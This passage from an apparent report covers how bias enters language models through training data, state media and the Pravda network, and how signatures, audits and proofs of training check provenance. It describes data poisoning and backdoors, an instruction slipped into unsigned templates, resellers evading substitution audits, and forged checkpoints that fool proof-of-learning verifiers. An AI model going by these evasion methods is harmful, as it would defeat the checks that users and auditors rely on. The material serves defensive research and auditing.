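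Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran four pre-training filters over sentences from Common Crawl and examined those that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people as cisgender (not transgender). A list of slurs flagged fewer of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%), because it lacks the vocabulary that people use about transgender people. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately favoured cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary text could be lower.

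Quality filters also skew the data. According to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), they leave most toxic text in place, and the filtering affects mentions of men most. A developer who combines several filters therefore can't infer their net effect from what each is meant to do, and has to compare the text before and after filtering.

### Repetition and the weight of each source

A document that appears 17 times in the training text contributes to the loss 17 times. Developers remove duplicates partly for this reason, some more thoroughly than others. FineWeb's developers removed them within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online can enter the collection repeatedly. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would reduce Li and colleagues' 118 million articles to 58 million.

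*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes an extreme case. Common Crawl archived a January 2023 RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times that year. When the researchers gave the article's opening sentence to Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. This is good evidence that the article was in the training data, but not that the model would endorse the claim when a user asks about it. Models also don't necessarily reproduce pages that Common Crawl has archived. It held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, and the same test recovered none of them.

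Developers then decide how much to draw from each source. The share of any kind of text in the final mix is:

share in the mix = Σ (weight of source × share within that source)

By Nayeem and Rafiei's counts, for example, a mix drawn equally from the books and Wikipedia would have about 80% American spellings, and a mix of nine parts Wikipedia to one part books would have about 74%, assuming both sources use words with variant spellings equally often. Developers commonly choose these proportions by training small models on different mixes and comparing benchmark scores. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks contain little African American Language, so a developer whose training data lost most of it would see no drop in the scores.

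### Other models' text and post-training

Text that another model wrote carries that model's habits. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 21 public post-training datasets and found that 76% of 28.9 million matches were American forms. The share was lowest (65%) in Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote by hand, and highest (90%) in a WizardLM dataset generated with a language model. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. In Graf and colleagues' test, most of the planted brand claims survived rewriting by a model, and opinions that nobody planted would presumably survive too.

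In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the political leaning of the text used to train three models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
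|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Last part of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

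The classifiers missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning content may be higher. Post-training data contained less political content than pre-training data, but that content was more one-sided. In Olmo 3, it leaned the same way as the pre-training text, and the model's positions kept the same lean from the base model to the finished assistant.

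Post-training can also weaken or hide a bias, as it did in Graf and colleagues' larger models. DFRLab's researchers chose a base model for their memorisation test because post-training obscures what a model has learned. A user who tests only the finished assistant may therefore see little of a bias that further fine-tuning could bring back.

### From slanted text to slanted answers

Ceron and colleagues checked whether models' opinions follow their training text. They gave each model 72 versions of each of 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires and sampled 30 answers per version. The models' average positions on eight policy issues correlated with those of their training documents at 0.88 on average. However, the four pre-training datasets correlated with each other even more closely, at 0.96, so a model would match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own.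 Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not establish cause.

To establish cause, researchers have to change the training text and keep everything else the same. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early experiment of this kind on two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They continued each model's pre-training separately on six collections of similar size, each containing left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They removed posts that a classifier labelled hateful. Then they scored the resulting models on a 62-statement questionnaire that gives a social and an economic position, each between −10 and 10.

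Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, from the conservative side to the liberal side. This was the most striking result; most shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes. In most set-ups, text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 left models further from the centre than earlier text did.

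Feng and colleagues then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false claims. Overall accuracy changed by less than three percentage points, but the errors affected different groups. The version trained on left-leaning news scored higher on hate speech against Black people (89.9 versus 88.8), while the version trained on right-leaning news scored higher on hate speech against Christians (89.6 versus 87.8). Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden this difference.

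These experiments add slanted text at the end of training, when it has the most influence. Graf and colleagues mixed theirs in from the start, and it still shifted brand preferences despite being a tiny share of the training text. Their claims were planted, but training processes planted and sincere text the same way, so an imbalance of similar size in sincere web text should have a similar effect.

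### State media in the training text

Governments produce state media to persuade people, and developers who train on it seldom mean to pass on the message. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied this, mainly in China, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026). They searched CulturaX, an open multilingual collection, for Chinese documents that shared five-word sequences with news that the state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24%.

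Li and colleagues found that state outlets supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb's multilingual version. They counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues studied a different collection and counted the wording wherever it appeared. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart explains that the same phrasing spreads through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A developer who blocked the official sites would probably still collect much of the same phrasing.

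The team continued the pre-training of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights on state-coordinated news. After only 6,400 documents, the new model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original, on Chinese questions about China's leaders, institutions and politics. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's account for general readers, gives an example in which both models were asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original said that it was, and the retrained model called China a democratic country. The team warns that recently added documents influence a model more than others, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect better than its size in a commercial model.

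The evidence about commercial models is indirect. When given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, they supplied the second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text. Solomon Messing, another co-author, reports substantially higher rates for newer models. In blind comparisons, nine annotators rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one 75.3% of the time.

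The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries where one language dominates, models favoured the government more in the local language than in English where the press was less free. The team found the same pattern when it repeated the test on GPT-5.5. This is a correlation, and differences in post-training between languages could account for part of it. The team has no evidence that governments tried to influence language models in the past. In this report's terms, the resulting bias is unintended, even though the original text had a clear political purpose.

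### The Pravda network

The intent is clearer with Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to shape the answers of language models. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

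Some coverage, including Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), attributed this to training, but Sadeghi and Blachez had referred to the chatbots' "retrieved data". A chatbot that uses retrieval searches the web while answering and reads the results along with the user's question. Its weights stay the same, and the effect disappears if the search stops returning those pages.

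In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argued that search results explained most of what they saw. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to a Pravda site appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support the claim. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow prompts that matched Pravda stories and had little coverage elsewhere. The researchers call such gaps in coverage data voids, because a search has few reliable pages to return.

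They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompt set, for using obscure prompts and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own test was small, covering one day and only English prompts, and it could not distinguish what came from the model's weights from what came from search results. Still, retrieval is a good explanation for the link between narrow prompts and Pravda citations. Li and colleagues' experiment on territorial disputes also supports this explanation. Giving a model articles from a country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English.

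Pravda's claims may still enter the weights of later models. DFRLab counted 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all of them were in a single crawl of 2 billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it, and each developer's filters would remove some. Tests of Llama 3.1 405B could not show whether this happens, because its training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. To find out whether a claim came from the weights or from web search, a tester can ask the same question with search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from the search results.

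### Choosing a reference for neutrality

All these measurements compare a model or dataset with something else, and the choice of comparison can determine whether they show bias. Suppose a dam divides a country into north and south. The north has 70% of the people and has published 900,000 web pages about farms below the dam. The south has 30% of the people and has published 100,000. Each page describes one farm, and 20% of the northern pages and 80% of the southern pages report a lost harvest. An official survey of every farm finds that 56% lost their harvest.

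A model trained on such text has the lowest average loss when its predicted probability matches the frequency in the text. Three reasonable ideas of fairness then give three different targets for the question of how likely a farm is to have lost its harvest:

| Reference | Northern share of the text | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment: keep half of each region's pages | 90% | 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% |
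| Proportional representation: match the population | 70% | 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38% |
| Accuracy: match the survey | 40% | 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 80% = 56% |

A model that answers 38% is unbiased by the second standard, but it leans towards the south by the first and towards the north by the third. Each standard also has practical drawbacks. If the developer keeps 450,000 northern pages and 50,000 southern ones, proportional representation requires repeating every southern page almost four times, which makes the model more likely to memorise them. Equal treatment is ambiguous, because applying one rule to everyone may not remove the same share of everyone's text. For example, C4's blocklist applied to every page but removed a far larger share of the documents in African American Language than of the whole collection.

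Most people would choose the survey as the standard for a question like this one, but many questions have no survey. Nayeem and Rafiei tested their collections against an equal split of American and British spellings. By that standard C4, where 75% of the spellings are American, favours the United States. The United States has about 340 million people and the United Kingdom about 69 million, so a mix in proportion to those populations would be 83% American, and C4 would lean slightly British. Including India, Nigeria and Australia, where British conventions prevail, would make C4 lean American again.

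Political bias is harder still to judge, because it is unclear what the data should be compared with. A ratio of 1.77 left-leaning documents to each right-leaning one is unequal, but equal numbers need not match what voters think, and voters in different countries put the centre in different places. Waight and colleagues used the English answers as their baseline, which shows a gap between languages but not which answer is closer to the truth. Ceron and colleagues argue that real neutrality is unattainable, since giving every opinion the same room could mean including defences of Nazism. They ask developers to document the composition of their data rather than balance it equally.

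Nobody can test a developer's promise that a model is unbiased until somebody states the reference for measuring bias. Government rules that require ideological neutrality have the same problem, as do tests of political slant in finished models. An outsider can check a more specific claim, such as that a model's estimates of harvest losses fall within five points of the official survey in each language the model supports.

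## Signatures, provenance records and disclosure laws

Developers can vouch for a model by signing the released files, publishing a record of how they made them, or filing a summary of the training data when a law requires one. A signature identifies the exact bytes of the files, but a summary on a website usually identifies the model only by name.

### Checking a downloaded file

Cryptographic hashes, which some image datasets use to detect changed files, also work for model weights. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits however large the file is, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with a given hash. The chance of an accidental match is 1 in 2^256, or about 1 in 10^77. A user who knows the right hash can check a hundred-gigabyte download by computing its hash and comparing the two.

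The user also has to know that the hash came from the developer, and a digital signature is meant to show this. The developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A program combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that hash.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has turned this into a standard for models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that works like this:

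1. The developer hashes every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The developer lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest.
3. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
4. The user downloads the model, the signature and the developer's certificate, which contains the public key.
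5. The user's program checks the signature, hashes each downloaded file again and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

Developers who don't want to guard a private key for years can use Sigstore, a free signing service. They log in with an existing account, receive a certificate that soon expires, and leave an entry in a public log. The user then checks the name of the account. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the expected identity and the company that vouches for it.

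NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and calls itself the first major model hub to do so. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) lists Google's Kaggle as another hub that has adopted the same signing format. NVIDIA's instructions have the user fetch the model, signature and certificate from NVIDIA's own service. Checking the signature detects a copy altered on another site. An intruder who controlled the service could replace all three, so a careful user would get the certificate once and keep it.

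*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign a model's weights but not its templates, the text that software wraps around each user's message. It also reports that open hubs rarely have signatures for a whole release. Someone could add an instruction to an unsigned template, and the weights would still pass the signature check.

NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, so the signature also covers any bias that somebody planted during training.

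### Compressed copies

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files that the developer signed. The copy stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party usually makes the copy, and the developer's signature does not cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often an outsider could rebuild such a copy byte for byte from the published inputs. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, on the sharing site Hugging Face, and 198 of them contained usable files.

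None of the 198 met the standard, because none recorded the full build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings). For 148, an outsider could at least obtain the source weights and calibration data. In Debian, a Linux distribution whose volunteers have worked on this problem for a decade, more than 96% of packages rebuild identically.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the four-bit files. After they added two missing details (a compiler setting that affects rounding and the exact number of bits assigned to each part of the model), they matched seven of eight files on one type of processor and five of eight on another. The mismatches in this trial therefore looked like the result of poor record-keeping, with no sign of tampering.

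Small differences between honest builds can hide an attacker's changes. In one study's tests, changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million in a model with 8 billion, could pass for ordinary rounding noise. A targeted edit evaded the statistical check, so the researchers recommend accepting only an exact match. Even an exact match does not help if the source weights are malicious, since an attacker can craft weights that misbehave only after quantisation, and an honest rebuild would reproduce the flaw.

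### Models behind an interface

Someone who rents a model through an API (application programming interface) sends text and gets text back, so they have no file to hash, and a signature published elsewhere can't show which weights produced an answer. The user may also be dealing with a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models without documenting how they get it, and found that 17 such services had been used in 187 academic papers.

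The team audited three of the services in depth, using prompts chosen to reveal differences between models. Of the 24 model offerings they checked, 11 failed to match the advertised model and three more differed substantially from it. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official interface and about 37% through the three resellers. The researchers caution that a match with some other model supports a suspicion of substitution but can't prove it.

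Subtler substitutions are harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to tell a model from its quantised version, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking the model for its name didn't help either, because a provider can add a hidden instruction to give a false one. The strongest software check compared the probabilities behind each token with those of a trusted copy, but not all providers disclose these probabilities, which also vary somewhat with hardware and software.

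The best recent test for open-weight models needs only the returned text. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the fact that honest providers also run the same model differently. For example, they may choose a different temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, runs the advertised model locally and scores each returned answer:

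z = Σ (s − H) ÷ √(Σ σ²)

Here *s* is the surprise at each token, −log p, and *H* and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the local model's predicted distribution there. The sums run over all tokens in the answer. A typical answer scores near zero, and one that a different model wrote tends to score high. The auditor picks the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch balance around zero, which corrects for most differences that have an honest cause, and then counts the answers that still score above 3.

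Local simulations of many legitimate set-ups determine how many odd-looking answers the test tolerates. In the four experimental conditions, the limit was between five and eight out of 200. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, about 20 of the 200 answers come from that model, and the test raises an alarm only if the number of those that look odd exceeds the limit.

Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 ordinary commercial services offering Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B. Its false positive rate was at most 6.9% on each service. When 10% of requests went to a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. It did worst when the substitute was the previous version of the same model. When that version came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers,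 the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted.

The test also flagged one service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. That service documents that it adds its own instructions to each request. The flags are technically false alarms, since the model may well have been the right one, but a user worried about bias would probably want to know, because added instructions can slant answers as effectively as a different model.

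This method needs the weights, so it can't check resellers of closed models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, instead compare the reseller with a trusted service such as the developer's own. They repeatedly ask both to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have characteristic preferences even when asked to choose at random, so the frequencies of their choices act as a fingerprint. An audit of five such questions and 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced, and detected full substitution at high rates among 16 models. As with Mei and colleagues' test, changed settings could trigger an alarm even when the model was the right one.

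Both tests can miss bias. A reseller could use a different model only for questions about one company or one election, and an audit made of everyday prompts or lists of colours would never trigger the switch. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller may also recognise the audit questions and send them to the genuine model. Both tests also use the developer's own model as the reference, so any bias the developer put there appears on both sides of the comparison and goes undetected.

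Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware, in which the chip signs a statement about the software and weights it loaded. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using this hardware cut throughput by less than 3%. However, the provider has to offer it, and the user needs a published hash to compare with the statement.

### Records of how a model was made

A signature on a model's files doesn't record their history, which developers describe in other documents. A datasheet describes in prose a dataset's sources, collection method, cleaning and known gaps. A model card does much the same for a model. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its datasets, parent model and software libraries. A signed build record, usually called an attestation, goes further by attaching statements about how the product was made to its hash.

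Developers often omit the information most relevant to checking for bias. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, in which developers disclosed the training datasets for only 14% and reported any information on bias for 18%. The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, list a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic way to check it, as Sharif notes in an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards.

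Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose making such records a condition of entry. Their admission gate is a program that an organisation runs before it lets a model into its own systems. It looks for signed statements of two kinds:

- **How the developer trained the model.** These identify the datasets and how the developer sampled them, the code version, the software environment, the training settings and random seeds, the type of chip, and the start and end times. They also include hashes of the training logs and the resulting files.
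- **What the developer released.** These give the model's name and hash, the file format, any program code inside, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions that the model needs to run.

The gate first checks the file format, because files in some formats can run hidden code when opened. It then verifies any signatures and build records and scans the accompanying software. An organisation can also add warnings from its own monitoring tools. The gate then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reasons.

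Tan and colleagues have not measured how well the gate works. Their four-page position paper gives a worked example, in which the gate quarantines an unsigned model in an unsafe format, and a plan for trials with tampered software packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and backdoored models. The proposed score is the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. This could overstate how well the gate detects backdoors, because a model with missing records would trigger a rule even if the gate had detected nothing wrong with its behaviour. A backdoored model with complete, signed records could pass. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning can't fully detect subtle backdoors.

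Signed training records have some value even when the data are secret. A dataset's hash reveals nothing about its contents but commits the developer to one version, so the developer can't secretly substitute a cleaner dataset if an inspector later gets access. The hash doesn't prove that the training run used that dataset. Checking that requires replaying the run or using secure hardware that attests to it.

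### Testing a model's ancestry

When a provenance record is missing or doubtful, an outsider can sometimes test whether one model descends from another. A company might present a model as its own work when it fine-tuned someone else's, and the copy could have inherited the original's biases. Comparing the two models' outputs is not a reliable enough test. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two Pythia models that EleutherAI trained separately on nearly the same text. The two models' answers were more alike than the answers of one of the models and its own fine-tuned version.

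Kuditipudi and colleagues use a trace that an independent model can't share. Language models remember recent training text slightly better than older text, and developers usually shuffle their data, so the order of the text is random. If a suspect model finds the later passages more predictable, in the order that one particular training run used, it almost certainly descends from that run. The test takes four steps:

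1. Take a random sample of *n* passages from the original model's pre-training data, and note when the model saw each.
2. Obtain the probability that the suspect model gives to each passage, and divide it by the probability from an unrelated reference model. This adjusts for passages that any model would find easy.
3. Compute the rank correlation ρ between these ratios and the training order.
4. Convert ρ into a p-value, the chance that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least as high.

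The last step uses a standard statistic:

t = ρ × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

The correlations are tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, so the sample has to be large. With ρ = 0.01 and a thousand passages, *t* is 0.3, and a value at least that large occurs by chance more than a third of the time. With a million passages, *t* is 10, and the p-value falls to around 10^-23.

The tester can choose the false positive rate in advance. A p-value cut-off of 0.01 will wrongly match 1% of unrelated models, whatever the training data contain, provided that the original developer shuffled them. All six unrelated models that the team tried gave p-values above 0.1. Among 41 models fine-tuned from Pythia or Ai2's OLMo, a cut-off of 0.01 would have missed three. All three were small, and fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict the original text. Someone willing to lower a model's quality can therefore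 hide its origin, so a high p-value is weaker evidence than a low one.

The test also appears to have exposed an error in a published record. The documentation for one widely used Pythia model says it was trained on the deduplicated version of its dataset. But the test gave a p-value of 10^-60 for the order of the data in the version with duplicates, and 0.91 for the order in the deduplicated version, so the model was probably mislabelled.

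The main obstacle is that the test needs the original data in their training order, which outsiders have only for a few fully open models. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who won't publish everything could release the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that third parties can run the test. Testers can query the suspect model through an interface and estimate the probabilities from its answers. At the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, a large test would have cost about $180. The test becomes harder if the second developer continued pre-training for a long time. After a further 2.3 trillion tokens of pre-training, the team needed 256 million tokens of test passages to get a p-value below 10^-4.

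A positive result identifies an ancestor of a model but can't show what the second developer added, so a user who trusts Olmo still has to check models that descend from it.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require developers or vendors to disclose something that bears on bias.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What they disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | A summary of training content on an official template | The public |
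| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | A high-level summary of datasets, covering 12 topics | The public |
| US federal memorandum M-26-04 | Vendors selling language models to federal agencies | Information about how they built, trained and modified the model | The purchasing agency |

The EU rule has applied since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, developers report the broad types and amounts of data, the main public datasets, and the domains that supplied the most scraped text (generally the top 10% by volume). They can describe private datasets in general terms. A list of domains would help someone check whether a model had trained on a state broadcaster's site, but it would miss most of the material that Waight and colleagues found, because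 official phrasing had spread through ordinary Chinese web pages.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these developers, but those who sign it don't seem to be more open about their training data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the transparency of 39 models. On training data, models from signatories such as Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI averaged 45.1%, compared with 51.2% for the rest. This is probably because non-signatories released more open-weight models, which tend to come with more documentation.

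California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the 12 disclosure topics. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the collection dates, any cleaning and its purpose, and the use of synthetic data. Several others concern copyright and personal information, but none of the 12 covers whether the data are balanced.

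The summaries can be quite general, since the law accepts ranges and estimates for the size of the data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator might learn a dataset's name and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor would make up about 0.000007% of Olmo 3's pre-training text, so a summary that gives the data's size as a range would not reveal them. A developer who had used C4's blocklist could truthfully report removing offensive pages without mentioning how much African American Language the blocklist also removed.

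OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The article also notes that the law has no enforcement provision of its own. The state's attorney general has to enforce it under a general unfair competition law. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it exposed trade secrets and indirectly tried to influence the views xAI's models express. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding nothing in its wording aimed at what models say. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28.

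Of the three, only the US federal rules address slant directly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued detailed instructions that December. The first principle requires models to put accuracy and objectivity first and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025). Applying the second principle raises the problem of choosing a reference for neutrality.

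OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to include the unbiased AI principles in new contracts for language models and, where practicable, to add them to existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies. They should ask for enough documentation to judge how a vendor manages risk, but according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), they should not demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must also measure and disclose political bias.

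The memorandum does not ban any particular model. It exempts national security systems and models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's alert on Mondaq. An agency that downloads an open model under such a licence therefore has no vendor to ask for documents and has to do its own checking.

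## Proving that the weights came from the declared data

A signature ties a model file to whoever signed it, and a published dataset lets anyone read what the developer says it trained on, but neither shows that the model was trained on that data. Zingg and colleagues point out that even when a developer releases a model's weights, data and code, outsiders have no practical way to confirm that the data and code produced the weights. A dishonest developer could train on an extra dataset and leave it out of the release, and an inspector searching the published text would miss it. A government audit has the same weakness, because its approval might rest partly on data or code that the developer never used.

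Reproducible builds let anyone check that an open-source program came from its published source code. They compile the code in a controlled environment and compare the result with the distributed program bit by bit, as Debian's volunteers do. The check is cheap and shows clearly whether the two match, so a developer who ships a mismatched program runs a real risk of being caught. Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness deters anyone much when nobody can run such a check. Retraining a language model, by contrast, is expensive (at least $2.75 million for Olmo 3), and it would not produce the same weights even if the developer had declared the data honestly.

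### Why two honest runs give different weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits during training and round after nearly every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, the result rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding. A training chip splits each long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the hardware.

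*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other sources of difference. Some chips round once when they compute a × b + c, and others round twice. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Random-number generators on different platforms produce different numbers from the same seed. Ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the text when the number of chips changes.

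Each discrepancy may affect only the last digit, but the next step then starts from slightly different weights, and training runs for tens of thousands of steps. Most training software has a "deterministic mode", which makes a run repeat exactly on the same machine but not on a different one. Someone who retrains a model on other hardware therefore has to decide how much difference to accept, and a cheater can hide a change inside that margin.

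Several research groups have proposed ways for a trainer to convince a verifier that a model's weights came from the declared data. All of them aim to let the verifier use much less computing power than the trainer used for training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) write in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that, without that saving, a government verifier would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

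### Proof of learning and the attacks on it

Researchers proposed proof of learning in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. The idea was that a genuine owner could show evidence of at least as much computation as the training required. Choi and colleagues describe the protocol:

1. The trainer saves checkpoints throughout the run, and records the settings and the order of the data between them.
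2. The verifier picks a few intervals between checkpoints and re-runs the training for each on the listed data.
3. The verifier compares the result with the checkpoint that the trainer recorded at the end of the interval.

The comparison allows for rounding differences by measuring the error relative to how far the weights moved:

error = |V − B| ÷ ½(|V − A| + |B − A|)

Here *A* and *B* are the trainer's checkpoints at the start and end of the interval, *V* is the verifier's own result, and the vertical bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. The verifier accepts the interval if the error is below a threshold.

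Other researchers soon found ways to cheat. Because a verifier can re-run only a tiny fraction of the intervals, a trainer can falsify a modest share of the checkpoints and probably escape notice. A trainer can also forge the data by adding carefully computed noise to real examples, or by reordering them, so that the gradients move the weights from one invented checkpoint to the next and the forged checkpoints pass the re-run. Finally, a trainer can choose supposedly random starting weights that are close to the finished model, and statistical tests of randomness are too loose to rule this out.

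The original proof-of-learning scheme only had to resist a cheater who uses less computation than honest training would take. That standard makes sense for ownership disputes, but a developer who wants to hide a planted bias might be willing to use more. Zingg and colleagues conclude that proof of learning is too fragile to give users sufficient guarantees.

### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues set the stricter goal of establishing exactly which data produced the weights, even against a trainer with a large budget. As before, the trainer hands over the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The main additions are a rule for choosing the random seed and a test of what the model has memorized.

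The trainer must compute the seed from the dataset itself:

seed = H(H(document 1), H(document 2), …, H(last document), r)

*H* is a cryptographic hash, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single character in one document gives an unrelated seed and order. A trainer therefore can't design a document to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches that document.

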